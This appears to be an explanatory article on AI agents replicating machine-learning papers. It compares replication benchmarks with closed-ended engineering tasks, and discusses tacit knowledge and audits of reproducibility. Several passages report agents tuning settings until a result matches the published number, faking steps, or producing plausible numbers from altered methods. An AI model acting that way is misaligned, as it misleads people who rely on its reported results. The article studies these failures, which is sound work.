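# Replicating research papers with AI agents: why underspecified work is harder than closed-ended engineering

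## What it means for an AI agent to replicate a paper

Replicating a research paper means obtaining its reported results again, independently of the people who first reported them. Scientists do this to check one another's findings and to learn a field, and since about 2024 they have also given the job to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running commands, writing code and reading the results before it acts again. Its harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Much of this work is in machine learning, where experiments take place entirely on computers and an agent can in principle carry out every step. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) also propose using replication to measure how autonomously a model could do AI research.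 Agents that write good software have nonetheless had trouble replicating papers, and there are several competing explanations.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication task in which an agent receives a PDF of a well-known paper with one results figure blanked out, along with the figure's caption. The agent has an hour to produce a plot and a write-up, using internet access and a one-seventh slice of an H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). One of the papers introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, and one of its figures shows that dropout lowers test error at every network depth and width tested. To redraw that figure, the agent has to build the networks, train them with and without dropout, and plot the test errors.

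The agent may not fetch the original paper, use existing code for it, or work out the missing values from numbers elsewhere in the text. It may use code from papers that this one cites, and ordinary software libraries for anything except the paper's core novelty. If the experiment is too big for the hour, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can and explain the reduction, but it loses credit for shrinking an experiment that would have fitted. Choosing a smaller version that still tests the claim is a modest research decision, and the agent has to make it alone because nobody answers questions along the way.

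### Rerunning and replicating from scratch

The dropout task is a replication from scratch, in which the agent rebuilds the method from the paper, without the authors' code, to obtain the results. Rerunning means regenerating the results with the authors' own code and data. This can still be laborious because old software often fails to install, but the code settles every choice in the experiment, including those the paper leaves out. Reproduction is best used as the general term for obtaining a paper's results again by either route.

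Authors do not follow any such convention. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. The older version of its scheme, *Artifact Review and Badging*, called a result "replicated" if another team obtained it partly with the authors' materials, and "reproduced" if the team obtained it without them. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two terms. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work with the same data and code, and "replicability" for a new study with its own data. An agent that rewrites a method and trains it on the original public dataset meets neither of the National Academies' definitions, because it uses the same data but new code.

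Agent benchmarks disagree about what "replicate" and "reproduce" mean, as earlier research did. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, uses "replicate" for testing a claim on new data. Starace and colleagues use it for rebuilding a paper's code from scratch, and keep "reproduce" for the later step in which the graders run the agent's code on a fresh machine. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, write "reproduce" throughout, even for papers whose authors released no code. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, calls the terminology confused, and *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out mutually incompatible definitions from six contexts. Readers of any study therefore need to check whether the agent had the authors' code.

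To count a replication as successful, ACM asked only that its results agree with the paper's within a tolerance suited to the kind of experiment, closely enough that the paper's main claims still hold. Somebody has to choose that tolerance, and if it is too loose, failed replications will be counted as successful.

### What a closed-ended task fixes in advance

A closed-ended task has its goal, environment and test of success in place before the agent starts. Much of what people know about agents' engineering ability comes from benchmarks of this kind, and how they work matters for the comparison with replication.

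*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, and the project's code from before the developers resolved it. It then submits a set of edits, called a patch. The grading program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix, and a median of 51 more check that existing functions still work. The issue counts as resolved if the patch applies and all the tests pass. The agent does not receive the tests that came with the fix, and it is free to solve the problem differently from the developers.

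The work is still hard, because the agent must find the few lines that need to change in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. But Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept only those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass, so they excluded any problem for which nobody had written a decisive test.

Terminal-Bench does something similar for command-line work, such as compiling code, configuring systems or training models. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it has 89 handmade tasks, each with a written instruction, a container (a packaged software environment), a suite of tests and a reference solution. The reference solution shows that somebody has completed the task in that environment.

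*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) leaves more open. It collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets the competition's description and data, trains any model it chooses and submits a file of predictions. Grading code computes the metric the competition set in advance, and the agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal according to where its score would have placed on the human leaderboard. During the run, the agent can check that its file is valid but can't see its score. But it knows the metric and has labelled examples, so it can set some aside, estimate its score and keep each change that improves the estimate.

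Engineering tasks vary in how closed-ended they are. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) notes that the original SWE-bench contained vague problem descriptions and overly specific tests, which led OpenAI and the benchmark's makers to produce a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified. Closed-ended tasks can also be long. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes successors to SWE-bench, including SWE-bench Pro, that require longer exploration of more complex code.

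### What replication leaves to the agent

Salunkhe and colleagues observe that SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench fix the objective, the environment and the means of verification, whereas an agent reproducing a paper must first choose the experiment that establishes the paper's claim and build an environment that can run it. Papers usually report many experiments, and the headline one often needs the most compute. In their own benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues make part of this choice for the agent by selecting, for each paper, the reported configuration that needs the least compute but still supports the central claim. For SharpZO, a method of tuning prompts for models that handle both images and text, the target is a test accuracy of 79.42% on the EuroSAT dataset. The agent is given this target but must work out the configuration from the paper.

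The agent must also fill gaps in the paper. A description is underspecified when several implementations satisfy it but not all of them give the reported result. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an astronomy paper that allows a dozen runnable analyses with different answers. Some of what is missing from a paper is tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but do not write down. Starace and colleagues addressed this by giving agents an addendum of clarifications from each paper's authors, which makes the test fairer but also more closed-ended.

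Knowing when to stop is harder still. If the agent's number differs from the paper's, the cause may be a bug, a wrong guess about an omitted setting, an experiment too small to show the effect, or a mistake in the paper. If the numbers match, *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* points out that the agent may still have reached the result in a different way. In competitions, by contrast, a higher score is simply better. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that any approach with a high enough score will do on benchmarks like MLE-bench, so a good result there does not show whether the agent could follow somebody else's method and arrive at the published number. An agent that swapped in a stronger method might win a Kaggle medal without replicating the paper.

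Replication tasks differ in how much of the original work they give the agent. Falck and colleagues see a trade-off, because giving the agent more makes its attempt easier to grade but makes the task a weaker measure of replication. CORE-Bench, for example, supplies the original code and data, while PaperBench forbids the agent from looking at the original code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went beyond replication by giving agents only the research question of an unpublished paper and asking that paper's authors to review the agents' work. When no test can determine whether an attempt succeeded, graders often use a judge, which is a language model that grades attempts. The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria that may carry different weights.

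| Task | What the agent receives | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a software issue (SWE-bench) | Issue text and the full codebase | Tests, including those from the developers' fix |
| Complete a command-line task (Terminal-Bench) | Instruction and prepared container | Test suite written in advance |
| Win a competition (MLE-bench) | Description, data and metric | Scoring code and a human leaderboard |
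| Rerun a paper (CORE-Bench) | The authors' code and data | Automatic check against known results |
| Reproduce one result (RECLAIM) | Paper, target and whatever the authors released | Judge that traces the number through the run's logs |
| Replicate one figure from scratch (Falck and colleagues) | Paper without the figure, and the caption | Judge with a rubric and the original figure |
| Replicate a whole paper from scratch (PaperBench) | Paper and authors' clarifications | Fresh run of the agent's code, then a judge with a rubric |
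| Answer an open question (Kirgis and colleagues) | The research question and some context | The original authors, as reviewers |

### Why replication might be harder

Falck and colleagues argue that existing agents struggle to replicate papers for three reasons. First, a paper lossily compresses the research that led to it, so the task is underspecified by definition. Second, agents have been trained mostly on well-specified, closed-ended problems, whereas replication requires exploration to infer what is missing. Third, a general replication task has no definite reward for an agent to optimize. The lack of a reward rules out some of the most successful harnesses. In AlphaEvolve, for instance, a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the search builds on the best, so the search can't proceed without an evaluator.

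*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) independently supports the point about compression. It holds that no article describes every assumption and step, and even counts this as an advantage for test-makers, because unpublished details cannot cause contamination (the presence of a task's paper, code or answer in a model's training data). But "by definition" is too strong. Plesser states the traditional ideal that a description should be detailed enough for others "with sufficient skills and means" to get the same results within experimental error. A paper can omit a great deal and still meet that standard if the omissions do not affect the result or if any competent reader would fill them in the same way. How much is missing is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on the reader.

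The claim about training is plausible but harder to check. Falck and colleagues cite two papers on training methods in support, but these don't list any commercial model's training tasks. They also build the reward they describe as absent, using a judge with a rubric for each task, and train their own agent, Faraday, on its scores. An agent still has no trustworthy reward to consult while it works. If it can see the published number, it could tune the experiment until the result matches, but this can easily produce the right number from the wrong method.

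"Harder" can mean that agents succeed less often or that the task calls for different skills. Success rates are measurable, but they depend on the model, the tolerance and the papers, and a lower rate on one benchmark than on another may only reflect stricter grading or larger experiments. As for skills, Kirgis and colleagues argue that hill-climbing does not enable agents to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again. Falck and colleagues cite that study as evidence about replication, which stretches it, since its agents never saw the papers in question. A replicating agent is given the hypothesis and most of the method, but it still needs some of the same judgement, especially about what counts as evidence and when to give up on an approach.

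One sense can apply without the other. An agent may fail to replicate a paper because it runs out of GPU memory, which is an engineering failure but still lowers the success rate. And even if agents one day replicate most papers, replication will still take different skills from fixing bugs.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

The simplest explanation for an agent's failure to replicate a paper is that the paper omits information the agent needs. If so, the same agent should do considerably better on the same papers when given the missing details or the authors' code. Failures should cluster around the omitted details, and skilled people working from the same text should get stuck there too. Contamination can hide this effect, because a model trained on the authors' code may fill the gaps from memory.

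If agents fail because of their training, the paper contains enough information for a competent reader, but the agent can't yet use it well enough. Experts should then succeed with papers on which agents fail. Training on replication tasks should help without any extra information, even on papers from fields outside that training, and a better prompt should not help as much. Scattered information makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* suggests that the hardest part may be understanding why a parameter belongs to a particular dataset and question when the relevant information is spread through the document. An agent given those details in a list may well improve, as the missing-information account predicts, even though the paper already contained them.

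If the problem is poor persistence and checking, the agent had the information and ability it needed but stopped too soon or never compared its intermediate results with the paper's. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark of astrophysics papers, treats lack of persistence, conceptual errors and technical errors as separate kinds of failure. Evidence for this explanation would be unused time and unverified code in run logs, along with better results from a harness that only makes the agent continue or check its work. Agents can also abandon Kaggle competitions early, so early stopping would explain a gap between replication and engineering only if it did more harm in replication. It might do more harm there because no failing test shows that the work is unfinished.

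Finally, the grading or the paper itself may be at fault. A judge can reject a sound replication or accept a fabricated one, and *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* warns that a system can fake the steps. Wide disagreement between graders over the same run would suggest a grading problem. If the paper is wrong, a faithful replication should miss the reported number. There is strong evidence of such an error if the original code, run as the paper describes, also misses that number, or if several independent teams get results that agree with one another but not with the paper.

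## Theory: what papers leave out and how it can be recovered

### Lasers that nobody could build from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 (TEA) laser, and laboratories in Britain set out to copy it. The device was not especially expensive, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British and five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one. One American laboratory set out to follow an unusually thorough article, with scale drawings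 and manufacturers' part numbers, and its first step was to phone the authors to check the tolerances.

Some of the omissions were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also left out details that they did not know mattered. In one example, which Collins and Thorne (2026) return to in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, the laser had a capacitor about the size of a car battery, connected by a lead to the top electrode. A newcomer working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work, because the long lead had too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) for a device that runs on short pulses. People who had spent time around a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just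 above the electrode, which kept the lead short, and they could do this without understanding inductance.

Descriptions could also make requirements seem stricter than they were. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another group found the shape impossible to make. But a British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. A reader who has only the text can't easily tell which details are critical.

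### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, by what prevents people from writing it down, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it.

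Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because people keep secrets or because an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, but not collective knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. He adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to somebody who lacks them.

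*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues against the collective category, objecting that Collins infers collective facts from evidence that shows only social interaction. The dispute matters little for replication, since on either view newcomers pick up a field's habits through contact with the people who have them, or with their work.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge but changes what the terms mean. Its somatic knowledge is whatever an agent can learn only by running code and watching what happens, rather than knowledge held in the body. Its collective knowledge consists of a research community's training tricks and preprocessing conventions, which the system writes into a knowledge base. Under Collins's definitions, anything that can be listed this way looks relational, because someone could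 have written it down by making the effort. Collins classifies missing details by why nobody wrote them down, while Li and colleagues classify them by where an agent could find them.

### Tacit knowledge as a set of decisions

Li and colleagues define Φ as the set of implementation decisions that an agent must get right to reproduce a paper's code. They write R ⊢ φ when a given agent can correctly determine a decision φ using resources R, and R ⊬ φ when it can't. They then define four sets of resources, each containing the one before it.

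| Resources | What the level adds | Decisions the agent can now determine | Example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The paper | Explicit ones | A stated learning rate |
| R1 | Cited papers and their code | Relational | A module that the authors reused from earlier work |
| R2 | Logs, errors and scores from running the replication | Somatic | A small constant that keeps a division from producing invalid numbers |
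| R3 | Code and run feedback from many papers with similar practices | Collective | The usual way to normalise a dataset |

Tacit knowledge is then the set of decisions φ in Φ for which R0 ⊬ φ but R3 ⊢ φ. A tacit decision is relational if R0 ⊬ φ and R1 ⊢ φ, somatic if R1 ⊬ φ and R2 ⊢ φ, and collective if R2 ⊬ φ and R3 ⊢ φ. The definitions assume that extra resources never make the agent worse, so each tacit decision belongs to exactly one kind.

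In one of Li and colleagues' cases, related code narrowed the options for a missing detail to two but did not determine which was right. A recommender system called PGL needs a graph that links similar items. FREEDOM, a related system, has code for a static graph, and LATTICE, another, has code for a dynamic one. The agent scores each candidate by its relevance to the target paper and adds a bonus for code that it can reuse unchanged. It picks FREEDOM's version, which agrees with PGL's official code. This was a good guess, but still an educated guess, because a general rule of preference settled the choice.

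The method for collecting conventions has a similar limit. The system groups papers with similar implementations and keeps a pattern if it recurs in at least about half of the group and improves reproduction on a validation set. This should capture what most authors in the group do, but it may mislead an agent about a paper whose authors did something else without reporting it.

The assumption that more resources never hurt is also doubtful for real agents. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, describe a "split-specification problem". The paper omits framework defaults and inherited conventions, so the agent falls back on what its model already knows. Requirements that the paper does state also drop out of the agent's working context during a long run. The resulting code often runs, passes basic checks and produces plausible numbers, but has an altered loss function or a generic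 training loop in place of the paper's algorithm. Giving an agent thousands of lines of related code could make this forgetting worse.

Because the definitions are relative to an agent, they also mix two of the explanations for agents' failures, missing information and a shortfall in the agent. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* describes agents that tried to reproduce a measurement of how widely a population of old stars spreads around the centre of the Milky Way. The result depended on a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds to the stars' parallaxes, the small apparent shifts from which astronomers calculate distance. The agents read this value in the original paper, but they did not see that it should govern the later calculation until they had run the analysis both with and without it. They could therefore determine the decision only at R2, so it counts as tacit under Li and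 colleagues' definition. An experienced astronomer might have settled it at R0, so measuring tacit knowledge with one agent can't separate the two explanations.

Some decisions fall outside R3. If researchers removed bad data by hand and lost the list of what they removed, related code cannot recover it. Li and colleagues' definition of tacit knowledge excludes such decisions, but they can still make a replication fail.

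Whether the reader can see that something is missing also matters. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of research ideas, separates ambiguity, where a definition or procedure permits materially different implementations, from incompleteness, where a layer, a data filter or the calculation of a metric is absent. An agent that reaches a missing data split knows it has to choose one, but it may settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence without noticing that there was another. A good example is the sentence "Agents have a memory module" in *ODD+LLM* (2026), which examines simulations populated by language-model agents. A programmer can easily implement that without asking what enters the memory or when it should be cleared.

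### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a paper leaves ten details unstated, and an agent guesses each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. On average it gets nine right, but the probability that it gets all ten right is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. This falls to 11% if the probability per detail is 0.8 and rises to 90% if it is 0.99, so fairly small differences in the quality of an agent's guesses can produce large differences in its success rate.

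Suppose the agent misses the reported accuracy and narrows the trouble down to eight decisions with three plausible options each. That gives 3^8 = 6,561 configurations, and at an hour of training each, trying them all would take about nine months. Changing one decision at a time from a baseline would take only 17 runs, one for the baseline and two for each decision.

This shortcut fails when decisions interact. Suppose the original experiment used a high learning rate with warm-up, a gradual rise in the rate at the start of training. The agent's baseline has a low rate and no warm-up, and reaches 76%. Raising the rate alone makes training collapse, and adding warm-up alone changes little, so the agent rejects both changes, although together they would have given 80%. Testing every pair of changes too would bring the total to 129 runs and would still miss any effect that needs three changes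 at once.

The astronomy case in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* was small enough for an exhaustive search. Three definitions of the star sample, two choices of which part of the sky to include and two treatments of the parallax correction make twelve analyses. All twelve ran successfully and gave values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. One gave about 2.70, close to the published figure. Changing one choice at a time would have covered only five of the twelve. Most machine-learning experiments take too much compute for an agent to try every combination.

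### Why a match or a miss settles little

Training a neural network also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different accuracy. In the invented example, accuracy across seeds follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The paper's accuracy and the agent's each come from a single run, and a grader accepts any result within one point of the paper's.

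At a one-point tolerance, an agent that gets every detail right will then miss the paper's result about 16% of the time, and an agent whose configuration is one point worse than the paper's will match it about half the time. Widening the tolerance to two points nearly eliminates misses by correct replications, but the worse configuration then passes 92% of the time. Running more seeds would help only partly. Even if the agent averaged over hundreds of runs, random variation in the paper's single run would still make a correct replication miss about 5% of the time at the one-point tolerance.

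So a match does not identify the configuration that produced it, and with thousands of candidates, many may fall within the tolerance. Loosely worded claims make this worse. In an experiment in *ODD+LLM*, simulated agents converged on a shared convention under several plausible implementations of one description, but the convention differed between implementations. A grader who checked only for convergence would have passed all the implementations.

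A failure to match the paper's result is just as hard to interpret, since the cause could be chance, the agent's mistakes or the paper's. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) closely follows physicists at Glasgow University who were given a wrong target in the late 1990s. They were trying to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how long a crystal rings after it is struck. A visiting physicist from Moscow left them a crystal that he said had a very high value. They tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks and did not get close to that value. When they wrote to him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. The Russians' general claim was still sound, and in June 1999, with the same physicist back in Glasgow, the group obtained a high value from another crystal.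 It is debatable how far such stories generalise. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that begins with the sapphire dispute, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

Collins calls the deeper difficulty the experimenters' regress. Normally an experimenter shows competence by getting a result in the right range. When a replication is meant to test a disputed claim, nobody can apply that standard, because the dispute is about what the right range is. Anyone who uses agents to check the literature faces the same problem. If they treat a match with the published number as proof that the agent did the work properly, they can't also treat the agent's result as independent evidence for that number.

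A programmer with a failing unit test has an easier task. A unit test is a short program that compares the output of one piece of software with the expected output. It usually takes seconds, gives the same answer each time and shows which value is wrong. Different repairs may make the test pass, just as different configurations may match an accuracy figure. This rarely matters to the programmer, who wants working software, but it matters in replication because the point is to test the described method. The laser builders were closer to the programmer's position, since they could see whether a laser worked even though they often had no idea why it failed.

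### Exploring by hypothesis

Falck and colleagues say replication requires "hypothesis-driven" exploration, which in practice resembles careful troubleshooting. In the earlier example of the invented paper, suppose the agent's first full attempt reaches 76.4% against the reported 80.0%.

The agent starts by listing possible causes of the 3.6-point gap. The authors may have used data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) without mentioning it, trained for longer, or cropped the test images differently. The agent's version of the new method may contain a bug. An unlucky seed is possible but unlikely enough to drop from the list, because 3.6 points is about five times the typical chance difference between two runs.

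The agent then ranks the remaining candidates by how plausible each one is and how long it takes to check. Suppose there is a 50% chance that augmentation is the cause, and testing it takes 40 minutes because the agent has to retrain the network. Cropping has only a 20% chance of being the cause, but testing it takes two minutes because the agent can reuse the network it has already trained. If the agent stops as soon as it finds the cause, the two checks take 41 minutes on average with augmentation first and 34 with cropping first. In an hour-long task, saving those seven minutes may leave time for a final run.

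The most useful experiment is one for which the candidate explanations predict different results. Without augmentation, a network tends to fit its training images too closely, so its training accuracy should be higher than the authors' and its test accuracy lower. Too little training should lower both. If the paper includes a plot of training accuracy, the agent can compare it with its own log and tell the two explanations apart without running another experiment.

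Papers often give other intermediate quantities that can be used in the same way, such as a model's parameter count, the size of the dataset after filtering and the score of a baseline. Suppose the paper's baseline, trained without the new method, scores 74.1%, and the agent's scores 70.6%. The new method adds 5.9 points in the paper and 5.8 in the agent's runs. The agent has therefore probably implemented the method correctly, and the fault is more likely to be in something the baseline and the new method share, such as the data or the test procedure. In the astronomy study, the selection rule stated in the paper yielded nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the published analysis used roughly 18,000 to 20,000. That mismatch pointed to the sample definition before anyone had to interpret the final figure.

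The sapphire experiments show the value of quick, rough tests. The Glasgow physicists used to pump air out of their vacuum chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. For exploratory runs, their Russian visitor stopped after half that time and accepted a poorer vacuum, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal from silk thread for most runs, because tungsten wire could give a better result but was much harder to clamp. An agent can similarly debug on a small model or a tenth of the data, provided the fault it is looking for still appears at that scale.

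The physicists said that, above all, they had learned patience. They had tended to accept a value once several runs agreed on it, while their visitor would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He persisted partly because he knew how hard the measurement was and that a high value was achievable. Collins proposes that papers should report this difficulty, for example by saying how many months and failed runs a result took. Papers seldom do, so an agent that gives up after three attempts may lack persistence, or it may have had no way to know that the original took fifty.

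### Tuning until the number matches

An agent that can see the target has the easier option of changing settings until a result falls within the tolerance. If each wrong configuration independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one match in 17 attempts is 58%, even if the paper's method never worked. The agent would then have a configuration that gives 80.0% without knowing whether the method described in the paper does.

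Li and colleagues' system runs some of this risk. It repeatedly revises its code until the gap between its result and the official one falls below a threshold or it runs out of iterations. The researchers also had experts rate how faithful the finished code was to the paper, which can't be judged from the gap alone.

An agent can use the published number to discover that something is off, but matching that number is not confirmation if the agent chose its settings to hit it. The settings need independent support, such as a sentence in the paper, the code of a cited project, or a second reported result that the agent did not use for tuning. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* fixed its twelve analyses and their stopping rules in advance, and looked for a match only after every analysis had run. It still asked why anyone should prefer the matching analysis to the other eleven. Part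 of the answer was that the original paper had reported the parallax correction used in that analysis. Falck and colleagues likewise insist that an agent can reproduce a plot perfectly without having replicated the experiment.

### What if the model already knows the conventions?

A modern language model has trained on a great deal of public code, including the library defaults and preprocessing habits that authors do not mention, so it starts with much more than the paper, which is all the argument so far has assumed an agent has. In Li and colleagues' terms, the model contains much of what R3 is supposed to supply before the run begins. Their definitions can accommodate this because they are relative to an agent, but the set of tacit decisions might then be very small.

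Collins and Thorne doubt that a model can learn so much from reading. They argue that new scientific knowledge circulates first in conversation within small groups of experts, while language models learn mainly from what people later write down. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) grants that these models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did, but denies that learning from the internet is equivalent to it. This argument is most persuasive for very new methods and laboratory skills, and weaker for machine learning, where researchers publish so much of their practice as code. An agent can also run experiments and find tricks it has never read about. Collins himself acknowledged in 1974 that a laboratory might reinvent the TEA laser without any literature.

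Filling most of the gaps in a paper may not be enough to replicate it. Suppose an agent knows eight of ten unstated details for certain, because they are conventional, and has to guess between two equally likely options for each of the other two. Its average accuracy per detail is 90%, but its chance of getting all ten right is only 25%, compared with 35% if it made ten independent guesses that were each 90% likely to be right. The details it can't guess are also likely to be those where the paper departs from common practice, and these have a good chance of affecting the result. However, an agent that recognises which codebase the paper built on could get all the inherited details right at once. If each guess is right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how the errors overlap.

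The agent also needs to know which of its guesses are doubtful. If it has guessed ten two-way choices and up to two may be wrong, it has four configurations to try when it knows which two are doubtful, and 56 when it doesn't. Broad knowledge of conventions can therefore turn a hopeless search into an easy one, but only if the agent can tell what it knows from what it is assuming.

We can't tell from the theory how often agents are in that fortunate position. It doesn't include estimates of how many omissions in a typical paper change the result or how often those details interact, and the 90% used here was assumed for convenience. The theory also can't show that replication is harder than engineering in general, because a programmer with a vague bug report and no useful tests has to guess what somebody meant too.

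## Audits of published papers: how much is missing

Researchers can estimate how often omissions in papers matter by trying to rebuild published work and recording what happens. Several groups have done this for machine learning, and others have checked larger numbers of papers without rebuilding them.

### One researcher's record

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes six years of attempts to implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. The attempts succeeded for 162 papers (63.5%). An attempt counted as a success if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims, and the tolerances were fairly generous. For example, if a paper reported that its method was 700 times faster than a rival, a 300-fold speedup was close enough.

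Some of the successful reproductions needed the authors' help. Raff wrote to authors with questions about 50 papers and got replies about 26. Raff reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not answer. Excluding the 22 reproduced after a reply, the total is 140 of 255 papers, or 55%. Collins's laser builders likewise succeeded after telephoning someone with a working laser. But a reply may also have encouraged Raff to keep going, and authors who answer questions may write clearer papers.

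Ten of the 26 features that Raff recorded for each paper had a statistically significant relationship with successful replication. Papers were replicated more often if they reported their hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose and the model does not learn) and had fewer equations per page. Papers with detailed pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-code) were replicated about as often as papers with none, while those with terse lists of steps were replicated less often. No paper that needed a computing cluster was replicated. Readability had the strongest relationship, but Raff scored it by how many times he had to read a paper before the implementation felt complete, so the score is itself close to a measure of how easy the paper was to replicate.

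These results depend on one person's background and interests. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms for which lecture notes were available, and none of the attempts on Bayesian or fairness papers succeeded. Raff also did not write down why attempts failed, so the evidence most relevant to how much papers leave out is also the weakest. The reasons Raff gives from memory include ambiguous notation, missing steps and small unreported settings that made a big difference.

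Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, recovered start and end dates for 90 of the reproduced papers. Reproduction took a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8, although these were calendar days, and the work was on and off. Any time limit therefore turns some slow successes into failures.

### Papers with code and papers without

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, set out to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers published in 2012, 2014 and 2016, but dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. They spent at most 40 working hours on each of the other 22, used the original authors' code where they could find it, and did not contact the original authors. They reproduced at least some results from six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, but from only five of the 15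 that shared data alone.

The gap is large, but the groups are so small that if code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The standard for partial success was also lenient. One paper met it because a single experiment out of 68 agreed with the original. The time limit probably hurt the papers without code more, since the team had to write the missing programs within the same 40 hours.

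Gundersen and colleagues think Raff's 63.5% success rate is probably too high, because his experience with similar methods made each new one easier to reproduce. In a later article in The Gradient, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff calls the rate a lower bound, because specialists might reproduce papers that he could not. Both points are reasonable, so any such percentage probably depends on who tries to reproduce the papers as well as on the papers themselves.

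The study by Gundersen and colleagues is more useful for judging which omissions matter. Twelve of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, but replications of these failed only slightly more often than the rest. Six papers did not report all their experimental settings, and only about two of those replications failed. By contrast, the team failed to replicate all five papers whose dataset did not match the version available online, and all four that did not explain how the data was split for training and testing. These numbers are too small to rank the omissions confidently, but they suggest that counting missing details is a poor way to predict whether a replication will succeed.

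### An audit of 56,800 papers

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) audited 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. It could cover this many because it checked only what the papers document and didn't try to reproduce them. A language model read each paper and answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the paper links to code or describes the experimental setup. Among empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. But only 1.7% of the 2024 papers documented all seven items.

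Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the reproducibility of AI research rose from 28% to 64% over the same period. They inferred this from the papers' documentation, using the success rates that Gundersen and colleagues had found: 86% for papers with code and data, and 33% for papers with data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% shared only data, so the estimate is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. It matches the share of papers with both only by coincidence. The success rates come from 22 papers published no later than 2016. The 86% rate is based on six successes out of seven, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 97%. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain.

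Code linked from a paper may be incomplete or hard to run. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, examined 1,008 code repositories linked from papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Only 39.2% had one of the two standard files for listing required software, although some of the others may have listed it elsewhere.

### When unreported details decided the result

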